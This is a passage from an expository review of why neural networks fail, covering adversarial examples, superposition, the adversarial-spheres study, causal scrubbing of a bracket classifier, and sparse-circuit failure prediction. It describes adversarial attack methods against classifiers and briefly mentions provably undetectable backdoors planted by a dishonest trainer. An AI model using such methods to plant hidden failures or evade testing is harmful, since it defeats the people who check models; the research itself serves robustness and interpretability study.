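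This may be compatible with the results of Gorton and Lewis. Distinguishing 1,000 classes of photographs puts much heavier demands on a ResNet18 than distinguishing ten, so Bereska and colleagues would probably predict a reduction. Their measure also depends on how well the autoencoder works, and they recommend it for comparisons, not as a literal count. Extra effective features also don't necessarily overlap if the layer still has fewer of them than neurons. But the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition looks wrong.

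### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to attack but is not the only possible cause. Their experiments with class totals support the first claim, because adding dimensions stopped the attacks from succeeding.

However, not every kind of superposition causes failures. Suppose three classes share two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart, so that every pair overlaps by −0.5. Each logit is then 1.5 times the total for that class minus half the sum of all three totals. The amount subtracted is the same for every class, so the class with the largest total always has the largest logit. Interference causes wrong answers in this task only if it affects some classes more than others.

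When h has at least two fewer dimensions than there are classes, this escape is no longer possible, because some change to the totals, u, leaves h exactly the same but affects some classes more than others. If the totals start out equal, adding a little of u gives the same h as subtracting it, so the network gives the same answer in both cases. The right answers are different, so the network must get at least one of them wrong, whatever its weights are.

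This distinguishes interference from the imprecision of the first view. The ten-weight network in *AlgZoo* could do its task exactly, but training just misses the right weights. When features interfere, no such weights exist, so more precise training can't remove every failure. Removing them all requires giving the network more dimensions or having it represent fewer features.

Superposition isn't necessary for a classifier to be vulnerable to small input changes. The invented classifier that adds up 3,072 numbers has no second feature to interfere, yet tiny shifts in those numbers still reverse nearly all its answers.

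Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks, and later results haven't settled the question. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet directly set the level of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changes. Narrowing a layer comes close, but it also lowers ordinary accuracy and limits how the attack can move the activations.

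### What an interference failure reveals

In the class-total task, an attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), so someone with attacks between many pairs of classes could work out how the directions are arranged without looking inside the network. They could not tell the network from a rotated copy from these attacks alone, because both have the same weaknesses.

We can still learn little about the algorithm's steps from the arrangement. All the networks trained on this task follow the same steps, encoding the evidence and then comparing one reading per class, but those with different arrangements fail on different inputs. In the image classifiers, the attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" showed how the directions for "horse" and "ship" relate to those for "truck" and "car", but not how the network recognises a truck.

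The arrangement may reveal more about the data. Vision transformers trained from different random starts developed similar overlaps, such as "cat" being relatively close to "dog". But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of photographs, it reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its class vectors were about equally far apart, and their order varied with the random start. They infer that the similar overlaps reflect which classes are hard for a network to tell apart.

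Interference does indirectly reveal an assumption built into the learned algorithm, that certain features rarely occur together. We should therefore expect failures even without an adversary, on natural inputs where unusually many features are active at once. The two features that share one dimension fail in this way on one input in 400.

When the same features are needed for almost every input, a network can't rely on this assumption. Bereska and colleagues found that transformers used about 10 effective features to sort short sequences and 12 to reverse them. When the researchers squeezed the activations into fewer dimensions than that, the networks began to fail instead of packing the features more tightly. If other small algorithmic tasks are similar, failures on them are more likely to come from imprecise weights or a shortcut than from interference.

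## Fifth view: failures have general causes and say little about the algorithm

Imprecise weights, shortcuts and interference are all faults in how a particular network computes its answers. On the fifth view, most failures come from causes that nearly all networks share, such as inputs made up of hundreds of numbers, training that reduces average error, and tests that don't suit the network. If so, networks with very different algorithms should fail in much the same way, and a failure would reveal little about the algorithm a network learned.

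A network can be fragile without having learned a wrong procedure, or any procedure. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) cites proofs that in certain networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, a small change to any given input is enough to flip the answer. The paper adds that these proofs can't account for trained networks, whose weights aren't random.

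### Many small changes in one long sum

Goodfellow and colleagues trace adversarial examples to the weighted sums that every network computes. Suppose an adversary can change each of n inputs by at most ε. To increase the sum w · x as much as possible, the adversary raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. If the weights have an average size of m, the sum grows by

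ε · m · n.

For an image of 784 pixels, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the sum grows by 3.9. In a classifier with two classes, that can reduce the probability of the right answer from 0.88 to 0.12. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the sum by only 0.14. With four times as many pixels, the effect of the deliberate change would quadruple, while the typical effect of random changes would only double.

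Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a classifier with no hidden layers, which tells handwritten 3s from 7s with a single weighted sum. It misclassified 1.6 percent of ordinary digits and 99 percent of digits altered by this method with ε = 0.25. Networks with hidden layers can in principle resist such changes. But Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers prefer components such as ReLU because their almost linear behavior makes training easier, and that this behavior also leaves the network open to the same attack.

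Adversarial training reduced the error rate of one of the paper's networks on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, so a network with near-linear components doesn't have to be as fragile as ordinary training leaves it. The attack also reveals something about what the network learned, because the formula implies fragility for almost any long list of weights, but the changes that succeed depend on the particular list. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, the best change to each pixel has the opposite sign to that pixel's weight if the digit belongs to the class with the higher sum, and the same sign otherwise.

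### A few large changes

An adversary can also change a few inputs by a large amount. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that in a ReLU network with m classes, changing about m inputs should be enough to get any answer. In outline, their method works as follows:

1. Choose an input x from one class and an input y from another.
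2. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's m outputs are a linear function of its inputs. Adjusting about m of the inputs is then usually enough to move all m outputs in any desired direction.
3. Move the outputs for x slightly towards the outputs for y.
4. Repeat, always adjusting the same inputs, until the outputs match.

In an experiment with ten classes of handwritten digits, the researchers found sets of 11 pixels they could change to switch a network from one confident answer to a confident answer for any other digit.

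The argument assumes that inputs can take any value, however large. Pixels have a limited range, so Shamir and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't apply directly to images. A change of answer is also not always a mistake. ARC's hand-built network for pairs of numbers correctly changes its answer when one number rises above the other. The argument shows that a few inputs can control the output, but whether this causes a failure depends on the task.

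### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018, earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a task with a simple, exact rule. The network has to tell which of two spheres a point in 500 dimensions is on. Both spheres are centered on the origin, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so any threshold between these totals solves the task.

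The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. The network classified 20 million new points without an error, with an average loss below one billionth. They then searched for errors by moving a point in small steps that raised the loss, rescaling it after each step to keep it on its sphere. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

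These errors are in-distribution, but so rare that random testing would almost never find one. The network's boundary between the classes looked nearly ideal when plotted on a random flat slice through the space, but on a slice along two directions chosen by the search, the network misclassified the entire outer circle.

### How the error rate limits the distance to an error

Gilmer and colleagues then proved that if a classifier misclassifies a given share of the inner sphere, most points on that sphere must be close to an error, whatever the classifier's design. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate.

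The proof looks for the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from the other points. By an older theorem, this is a cap, a single round patch centred on one pole. In many dimensions, even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, because nearly all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator. Each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 for 500 dimensions. A cap that covers 1 percent of the sphere therefore begins at a height of only 0.10. The formula gives these limits for 500 dimensions:

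| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 |

The researchers compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, from a network with one hidden layer to an eight-layer network with 29 million weights. Wherever errors were common enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the limit for all three designs. This is the best evidence for the fifth view, because the distance depended mainly on the error rate and hardly at all on the kind of network.

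The theorem doesn't fully explain the first network's errors. An error rate of one in 10 million would allow an average distance of 0.23, and the network's rate was probably even lower, but the search found errors at 0.18. The errors are therefore closer to ordinary points than the geometry requires.

The theorem also doesn't explain why a network makes errors in the first place. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, point out that a classifier that measures a point's distance from the origin is robust on this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust method, which uses the distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. If the method links every pair of points closer than a threshold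 slightly above 1.41, the inner points form one connected group and the outer points are isolated, and moving a point slightly doesn't change this.

Similar proofs exist for other kinds of data. Bubeck and colleagues describe a result by Fawzi and others for images generated from a list of d normally distributed numbers. A change of about one unit to this list can fool any classifier, although the list, treated as a vector, has a length of about √d. If small changes to the list cause only small changes to the image, every classifier of such images is fragile. Bubeck and colleagues object that people classify images robustly, and suggest that in realistic images a small change to the list may alter the picture greatly. Shamir and colleagues object to such proofs more generally, because natural images may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network assigns to a class and could all lie far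 from the boundary.

A test on handwritten digits supports these doubts. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of the digits but lies an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a far more robust network with about the same error rate, so something else must cause the fragility.

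### The learned ellipsoid

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network simple enough for them to derive its boundary from its weights. Its one hidden layer squares each weighted sum instead of applying ReLU. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, the network computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and classifies the point as "outer" if the total is above 1. The boundary is an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, and each α sets its width in one direction. The network is perfect if every α is between 0.59 (1/1.69) and 1. If an α is above 1, the boundary cuts into the inner sphere in that direction. If it is below 0.59, the boundary bulges beyond the outer sphere.

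When the researchers trained this network on an endless supply of new points, all 500 values of α fell in the right range. When they trained it on a fixed set of a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its α values were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong values and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

An invented example shows how so many wrong values can give right answers. Suppose half the α's are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point has about half its squared length in each group of directions. The total is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, so the network classifies the point correctly on either sphere. A point on the inner sphere fools the network only if more than three quarters of its squared length is in the directions where α is 1.2. Fewer than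 one random point in a trillion does, but an adversary can create one by moving a typical point by about 0.26.

More data solved the problem, but the quadratic network's errors do not look like ordinary overfitting, where a network adapts to accidents of its training points. Gilmer and colleagues started this network from weights with no errors and trained it further. Adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps, even though the average loss on test points fell. Ordinary overfitting would have raised that loss. The network lowered it by becoming more confident on typical points, while misclassifying some very rare ones. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) mentions local overfitting as a possible explanation for the ReLU network's errors.

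The ellipsoid fits the first view better than the fifth. The network adds up squares and compares the total with a threshold, which is the right procedure, and perfect values of α exist for the same design. As with ARC's ten-weight network, training misses these values because reaching them would barely affect the loss. But the errors in the weights are much larger here, since most values of α are outside a range 0.41 wide.

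With even larger errors, the procedure becomes a shortcut. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could ignore 62 percent of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. It would estimate a point's length from a sample of its coordinates, which is a different method from measuring it.

High dimension contributes to the failures by allowing hundreds of wrong values to cancel out on typical points, but the failures also reflect the learned weights. Errors on the inner sphere lie towards the directions with large α's, so a collection of them would show roughly where the boundary is too narrow.

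### Robust classifiers that training does not find

Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why classifiers are fragile. No robust classifier may exist, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right method yet. They argue against the data explanation by proving that, under fairly general conditions, a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists. The proof places no limit on computing time, which may grow exponentially.

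To show that the third reason is possible, they constructed a task in which a simple linear rule classifies the points correctly, but small changes to the points make it fail. A robust rule also exists, but it depends on a few random directions hidden among many. Along these directions, the data shares many statistical properties with ordinary noise. They proved that any method that learns from approximate averages over the data, as the usual ways of training neural networks do, must query a number of averages that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions to find a robust rule.

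Bubeck and colleagues designed this task to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial training to make a photograph classifier partly robust.

Frei and colleagues show that training can also fail to find a robust solution that is easy to write down. In their task, the data forms k clusters in d dimensions, each with one of two labels. The centres are nearly perpendicular to one another and lie √d from the origin. A network is accurate and robust if it has one neuron for each cluster and each neuron switches on only near its own cluster. The researchers analysed two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. They proved that once the loss is low enough, training leads to a network that classifies new points well but is fragile if there are many clusters.

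A linear rule that adds up evidence from all the clusters gives an idea of why. Suppose there are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with perpendicular centres, each at a distance of 100 from the origin. An adversary can fool the linear rule at the centre of a cluster by moving the point a total distance of 10, slightly away from every centre with the same label and slightly towards every centre with the other label. Fooling the network with one neuron per cluster takes a movement of at least 50. The change that fools the trained networks has the same direction as the one that fools the linear rule.

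This result holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights. A single change to the input, with its sign reversed for the other label, fools a network on almost all inputs and fools every other network that training could produce. This could explain transfer without appealing to hidden patterns in photographs or overlapping features. The theorem covers only two-layer networks and well-separated clusters, but nobody has proved the same for large image classifiers.

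This kind of training bias is a general cause, but it works by favouring one procedure over another. The successful change combines the centres of all the clusters, which suggests that the network adds up evidence from all of them instead of checking for one at a time. A shared cause of failure can therefore still reveal what the affected networks' algorithms have in common.

A dishonest trainer can also plant failures. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can hide these failures from every efficient test. A planted failure reveals little about how the network handles ordinary inputs, and a search that finds no planted failures doesn't rule them out.

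### Competence and performance

A wrong answer may also come from the conditions of the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). Infants drop their toys, but they also stare longer at an object that floats without support. This suggests that they know unsupported objects fall, and that they drop toys because they can't yet control their hands well.

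Image classifiers sometimes confidently label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle". These classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice, people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. Some of the classifiers' answers may therefore be the best available label and not misidentify the picture.

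Firestone doesn't explain away every failure like this. He cites a study by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All of them did little or no better than guessing, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether two shapes touch. People find the same-different task trivial, and Firestone concludes that the difference between people and these networks is deep.

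Another of his examples is less convincing as a case of hidden competence. Many image networks classify a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on images in which texture no longer predicted the label, the networks used shape instead. Firestone takes this to mean that such networks could have used shape all along. The architecture could have, but the new training changed the weights. The original networks may have relied on texture, in which case the failure correctly revealed what they had learned.

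Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so a mistake means that its knowledge is wrong. People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", but often understand them given more time. When Katzir asked GPT-3.5 to think longer about this sentence, it repeated its wrong analysis.

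Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, defend the distinction by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. One of their examples is a language model that can run its internal state through the same layers a variable number of times. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few passes it preferred "jars", but after more passes it correctly preferred "glow sticks". The weights were the same throughout, so the first answer didn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

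They also cite work by Nanda and colleagues on small transformers that learn modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. During training, such a network can develop a general method while still relying partly on memorised answers, which cause mistakes on new sums. The general method works once training removes the memorised answers, so an earlier mistake would be poor evidence that the network lacks the method.

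Katzir is right that nothing outside the weights and the input determines a network's answer, at least when the amount of computation is fixed. But the weights may contain several mechanisms, and one can spoil the output of another. His evidence from GPT-3.5 is also limited. Millière and Rathkopf cite later models, trained to write out long chains of reasoning, that do better on hard problems when they can write out more reasoning.

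Anyone could excuse any failure by imagining conditions under which the network would have succeeded. Millière and Rathkopf reduce this danger by asking which parts of the system cause the failure. A failure counts against the network's competence if it comes from the parts that produce the right answers elsewhere, but it may not if other parts interfere. By this standard, the errors of ARC's ten-weight network are failures of competence, however small, because the slightly unbalanced weights that cause them are the ones that make the comparison. The ellipsoid's errors are too, because they come from the same α's that classify every other point.

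Applying this standard requires looking inside the network. He, Nie and colleagues, in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, try to measure a language model's competence from its activations, using pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect. This can show that the activations distinguish the two sentences, but showing that the model uses the distinction when it answers requires a further experiment, such as changing those activations.

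## Can failures be predicted from the weights?

A good test of an explanation of how a network works is whether it correctly predicts where the network fails. ARC's analysis of its ten-weight network passes this test because it gives both the error rate and the pairs that cause the errors. Quirke and Barez's analysis of the one-layer adder also passed, because the adder had trouble with sums containing long runs of nines, as the analysis predicted.

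Researchers more often check how much of a network's ordinary performance an explanation accounts for. This check is weak when the network is almost perfect. If a network errs on one input in 10,000, an explanation that describes it as flawless is correct on 99.99% of inputs even though it misses every failure.

### A network that checks brackets

In *Causal Scrubbing*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tries to explain a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each. On random strings, about a quarter of them balanced, its loss is 0.0003 and its accuracy is 99.99 percent.

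A programmer could solve this task by reading the string from right to left, adding 1 for each closing bracket and subtracting 1 for each opening one. The running total is the depth, and the string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- The depth is zero at the left end, which means that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
- The depth never falls below zero on the way, which means that a closing bracket follows every opening one.

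The researchers think that the network applies the same two tests but uses proportions instead of a running total. At each position, a head in the first layer attends about equally to the bracket there and to all the later ones. Opening and closing brackets push its output in opposite directions, so the output gives the proportion of opening brackets from that position to the end. A depth of zero corresponds to a proportion of one half, and a depth below zero to a proportion above one half. For the string `())(()`, the values are:

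| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Depth, counted from the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportion of opening brackets from here on | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |

This string passes the first test because it has three opening brackets and three closing brackets. It fails the second at position 4 because the last three brackets include two opening brackets and only one closing bracket.

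The neurons in the first two layers turn the proportions into yes-or-no results. One head in the second layer and one in the third copy the result of the equal-count test from the first bracket to a marker at the start of the string, where the network gives its answer. The other head in the third layer detects positions where the proportion is above one half. On `())(()`, the two copying heads should push the answer towards "balanced" and the other head towards "unbalanced". A string has to pass both tests, so the answer should be "unbalanced".

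### Testing the explanation by swapping activations

The team tested this explanation with a method it calls causal scrubbing. If a head only reports whether the depth falls below zero, its output on one string should be as good as its output on any other string with the same result. Causal scrubbing makes every swap of this kind that the explanation allows, all in the same run:

1. Choose a string for the network to classify.
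2. For each part that is supposed to carry a piece of information, choose another string at random that agrees with the first on that information. Use the part's output on this other string.
3. For the parts that are supposed to be irrelevant, use their outputs on strings chosen without any such condition.
4. Compute the network's answer from this mixture and compare it with the right answer for the first string.

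When the network classifies `())(()`, for example, the output of the head that checks the depth might come from a run on `)(`, where the depth also falls below zero. The outputs of the heads that check for equal counts might come from a run on `()()`, where the counts are also equal. If the explanation is right, the loss should stay close to 0.0003.

The researchers report the result as a percentage of loss recovered. The intact network scores 100 percent. A network whose answers have been shuffled among the strings has a loss of 4.30 and scores 0 percent.

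| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads check for equal counts and one checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, but the first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, with details of how the network computes each check | 1.22 | 72% |

The second explanation came from a mismatch in the first. Some strings, such as `)(()`, have equal counts but start with a closing bracket. The two counting heads still pushed many of these towards "unbalanced", so they must have used more than the counts. The third explanation scores lower because every added detail allows more swaps. A single run can mix the outputs from up to 51 strings, so small inaccuracies add up.

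These percentages are less impressive than they look. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 percent, its share of the data, would have a loss of about 0.57, which is 87 percent on this scale. One of the researchers later acknowledged that the detailed explanation does worse than such a constant guess. The explanation still has some value, since the network after the swaps is right on 82 percent of strings, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced". The network's loss is high because it is often very confident when it is wrong.

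The method has a more serious weakness for predicting failures. Redwood Research points out that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always agree in the data, and can barely distinguish two that nearly always agree. An explanation could therefore attribute the right rule to a network that uses a shortcut, score well, and yet predict none of the failures.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up that line of work within months. In a small language model, for example, the team studied heads that continue a repeated phrase by copying what came after it the first time. The obvious explanation of these heads recovered only 35 percent of the loss, and the team had to complicate it in several ways to reach 86 percent. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very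 faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model.

### What uneven attention changes

One inaccuracy in the explanation of the bracket classifier concerns its first step. The head that computes the proportions should attend only to the current bracket and the later ones, but it also gives some attention to the earlier ones. The researchers therefore replaced the plain proportion with an adjusted one. If a share b of the attention goes to the earlier brackets, the adjusted proportion is

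b · (proportion of opening brackets before this position) + (1 − b) · (proportion from here on).

At position 4 of `())(()`, one third of the earlier brackets and two thirds of the remaining ones are opening brackets. If b were 0.2, the adjusted proportion would be 0.6 instead of 0.67. The string would still fail the test because 0.6 is above one half.

The researchers prove that the adjustment never changes the final answer. In their description, the head gives each later bracket more attention than each earlier one. If a string has equal counts and its later part has too many opening brackets, its earlier part must have too few. The later part has more influence on the adjusted proportion, which is therefore above one half whenever the plain proportion is. The two proportions can disagree when the counts are unequal, but then the string fails the other test anyway.

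With the adjusted proportion, a detailed explanation of the depth test recovered 84 percent of the loss instead of 77 percent. The adjusted proportion also explains why the head that checks the depth often fails to react to strings with many closing brackets and a single opening one at the end. The plain proportion at the last position is 1, the clearest possible violation, but most of the brackets before that position are closing ones, which pull the adjusted proportion down. The heads that compare the counts reject these strings instead.

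Uneven attention alone would therefore cause no errors, but it leaves less room for other inaccuracies. In the example above, it reduces the distance to the threshold from 0.17 to 0.10. The distance is smallest when a long string has a single fault near its start. Suppose a string of 40 brackets starts with `())` and has no other fault. Then 19 of the last 37 brackets are opening ones, a proportion of 0.514, which is only 0.014 above the threshold even before adjusting for uneven attention. If the network's other calculations are off by slightly more than 0.014, it will accept the string, so such strings are a natural place to look for errors.

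The researchers did not report a search of this kind. They expect irregularities in the attention to be one reason for the network's errors, and they suggest that describing the attention at each position could help predict adversarial examples. They limited their explanation to random strings, which the network almost always gets right. The training data also included harder strings that had fooled other networks. This network struggles with them too, but the researchers left them out because they would be much more difficult to explain.

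### Letters that repeat

A simpler analysis of even smaller transformers did find a failure by looking at the weights, though it was an informal study by a hobbyist new to this kind of work. The networks predict the next letter in 24-letter strings, each made of a random six-letter block repeated four times. They have one or two layers of four attention heads and no other neurons.

In these networks, each letter also affects the output directly, without passing through an attention head. This direct path can be written as a matrix of each letter's effect on the logit of every letter. In all three networks studied, almost all of this matrix's eigenvalues are negative. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which give each letter's effect on its own logit, so on average a letter makes its own repetition less likely. In some of the networks, certain heads suppress the previous few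 letters in the same way.

This usually helps, because a random letter matches the one before it only once in 26 times. But it should hurt on blocks such as AABBCC, where the network has to predict a repeat at every other step. The author measured the loss on such strings for two of the networks, one with two layers and one with a single layer modified so that a head can use the letter before the one it attends to.

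| | One layer, modified | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on random strings | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Loss on strings with repeated letters | 2.31 | 2.31 |

Some of this loss is unavoidable because nothing in the string predicts the six letters of the first block. Guessing them adds roughly 0.8 to the average. The repeated letters added another 1.07 in one network and 0.91 in the other.

This failure is in-distribution. About one random block in 17,600 consists of three pairs, so the 2.56 million strings in a training run would have included around 150 such blocks. They had too little effect on the average loss for training to remove the suppression.

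The study does not fully establish the cause of the increase in loss. A network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current letter and copies what followed it will also have trouble with AABBCC, because A is followed first by A and then by B. Switching off the direct path and measuring the loss again would show how much of the increase comes from the suppression. The author also predicted only which strings would be hard, not how much the loss would rise. Still, the author used the weights to identify a specific kind of input that random testing would rarely produce, and correctly predicted that these two networks would respond differently to strings unlike any in training.

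### Counting brackets in computer code

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers that are easier to interpret because most of their weights are zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

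The networks predict the next token in Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of a network that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" networks with the same loss on code.

One of the tasks is to close a list. Python encloses a list in square brackets, so a list inside another list may need to end with `]]` instead of `]`. The researchers are "reasonably confident" that one of their networks chooses between the two as follows:

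1. Each opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head attends about equally to all the tokens so far and so computes the average of the detector. A single activation stores this average.
3. A head in a later layer becomes active only if the average is above a threshold, and then makes `]]` more likely.

The network therefore measures the proportion of opening brackets in the text, not their number, and this can cause errors. As an invented example, suppose it outputs `]]` when the proportion is above 7 percent and `]` when it is below. In a text of 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 5 percent and a nested list with two gives 10 percent, so the network closes both correctly. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the flat list would raise the proportion to 10 percent, and the network would wrongly output `]]`. If the nested list grew to 40 tokens,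 its two brackets would make up only 5 percent, and the network would wrongly output `]`.

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them. A comment with unmatched brackets made the network close a flat list with `]]`, and a very long nested list made it choose `]`. The wrong answers on long lists closely tracked the strength of the activation that stores the average. These long-list errors occurred in the whole network, so nothing outside the circuit corrected them. Real programs can contain long lists and comments with stray brackets, so both failures are probably in-distribution, though rare.

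The bracket classifier from Redwood Research also computes proportions, but it compares them with one half. Half the brackets in any balanced string are opening brackets, so this threshold works for strings of every length. The proportion that indicates a nested list in code falls as the list grows, so no fixed threshold can work for all lists.

Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, although the researchers had not worked out how those networks count brackets. An explanation of one network can therefore predict the failures of others. The dense networks may not contain the same circuit, though, because the thinning of attention that Veličković and colleagues describe could make other ways of counting fail on long lists too. Testing the dense networks on misleading comments would be more specific, but Gao and colleagues report the shared failure only for long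 lists.

The method also has practical limits. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of the same ability, and the researchers have had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the bracket circuit, the six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The explanation uses only a few of these, so the circuit might respond to things the explanation leaves out on other kinds of code.

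To predict such failures, researchers would need to know what each weight does on all inputs, not just in one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of single weights can be explained in this way in sparse transformers, but not in dense ones.

### Predicting a failure without knowing its cause

A prediction can succeed even if the feature it relies on does not cause the failure. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition. The networks could therefore learn either rule, and all of them were at least 99 percent accurate on new strings of the same kind.

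The next test used out-of-distribution strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, while others rejected many or most.

To predict how a network would respond to the new strings, the researchers searched it for heads whose attention on ordinary strings separates positions where the depth is below zero from other positions. Among networks with two or three layers, those with such a head were more likely to reject the new strings. None of the one-layer networks had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule.

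The researchers found that these heads often don't explain the networks' success, although they seem to be a natural explanation. When the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some types had been working against the nesting rule. Many heads also behaved differently on the new strings. A quarter of the heads of the most common type, which switches its attention according to the depth at the end of the string, changed to a different pattern.

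Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that attention patterns can be useful traces of an algorithm even when they play no part in carrying it out. These traces can help predict failures, but only if the failures of many similar networks are already known. A single large network trained in a new way would have no such group to show which patterns go with which failures. Understanding a mechanism, such as the averaging in the Python network, can suggest a failure without previous examples.

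### Proving how often a network is right

Even a successful prediction may miss other failures, but a proof can put an upper limit on how many there are. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer, with one attention head and no feedforward neurons. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, so the researchers could try them all. On average, the networks got 99.92 percent right, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per network.

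The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, then copies what it attends to into the output. In the list 10, 20, 30, 50, almost all the attention goes to 50, and the network outputs "50".

The measured averages suggest two places to look for errors. In the list 49, 49, 49, 50, the number 50 gets 53 percent of the attention, and the three 49s together get 47 percent. A number that got all the attention would have a logit about 22 higher than the others, so here the logit for 50 is only about 1.5 higher than the logit for 49. The last number in the list also affects the logits directly, typically by about 2.5. This effect is normally too small to matter, but it could overturn such a narrow lead.

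The networks may also fail on lists of very small numbers, because the head does not reliably copy numbers below about 7. Only about one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers, so these lists would account for less than a fifth of the errors even if every network got all of them wrong.

Because attention computes a weighted average, it is possible to guarantee a certain accuracy without trying every list. For example, the network's output for the list 7, 12, 50, 30 is a mixture of its outputs for simpler lists, some made up only of 50, 30 and 7s, and others only of 50, 30 and 12s. If the network is right on all the simpler lists, it must be right on the original. A computer can therefore check the simpler lists and count how many of the 16.8 million lists the network is guaranteed to get right.

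Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Because small numbers get so little attention, a proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as if they were whichever of them is most harmful, and skip checking them separately. Of the 102 methods the researchers tried, these three show the trade-off:

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
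| Checking the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also grouping the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

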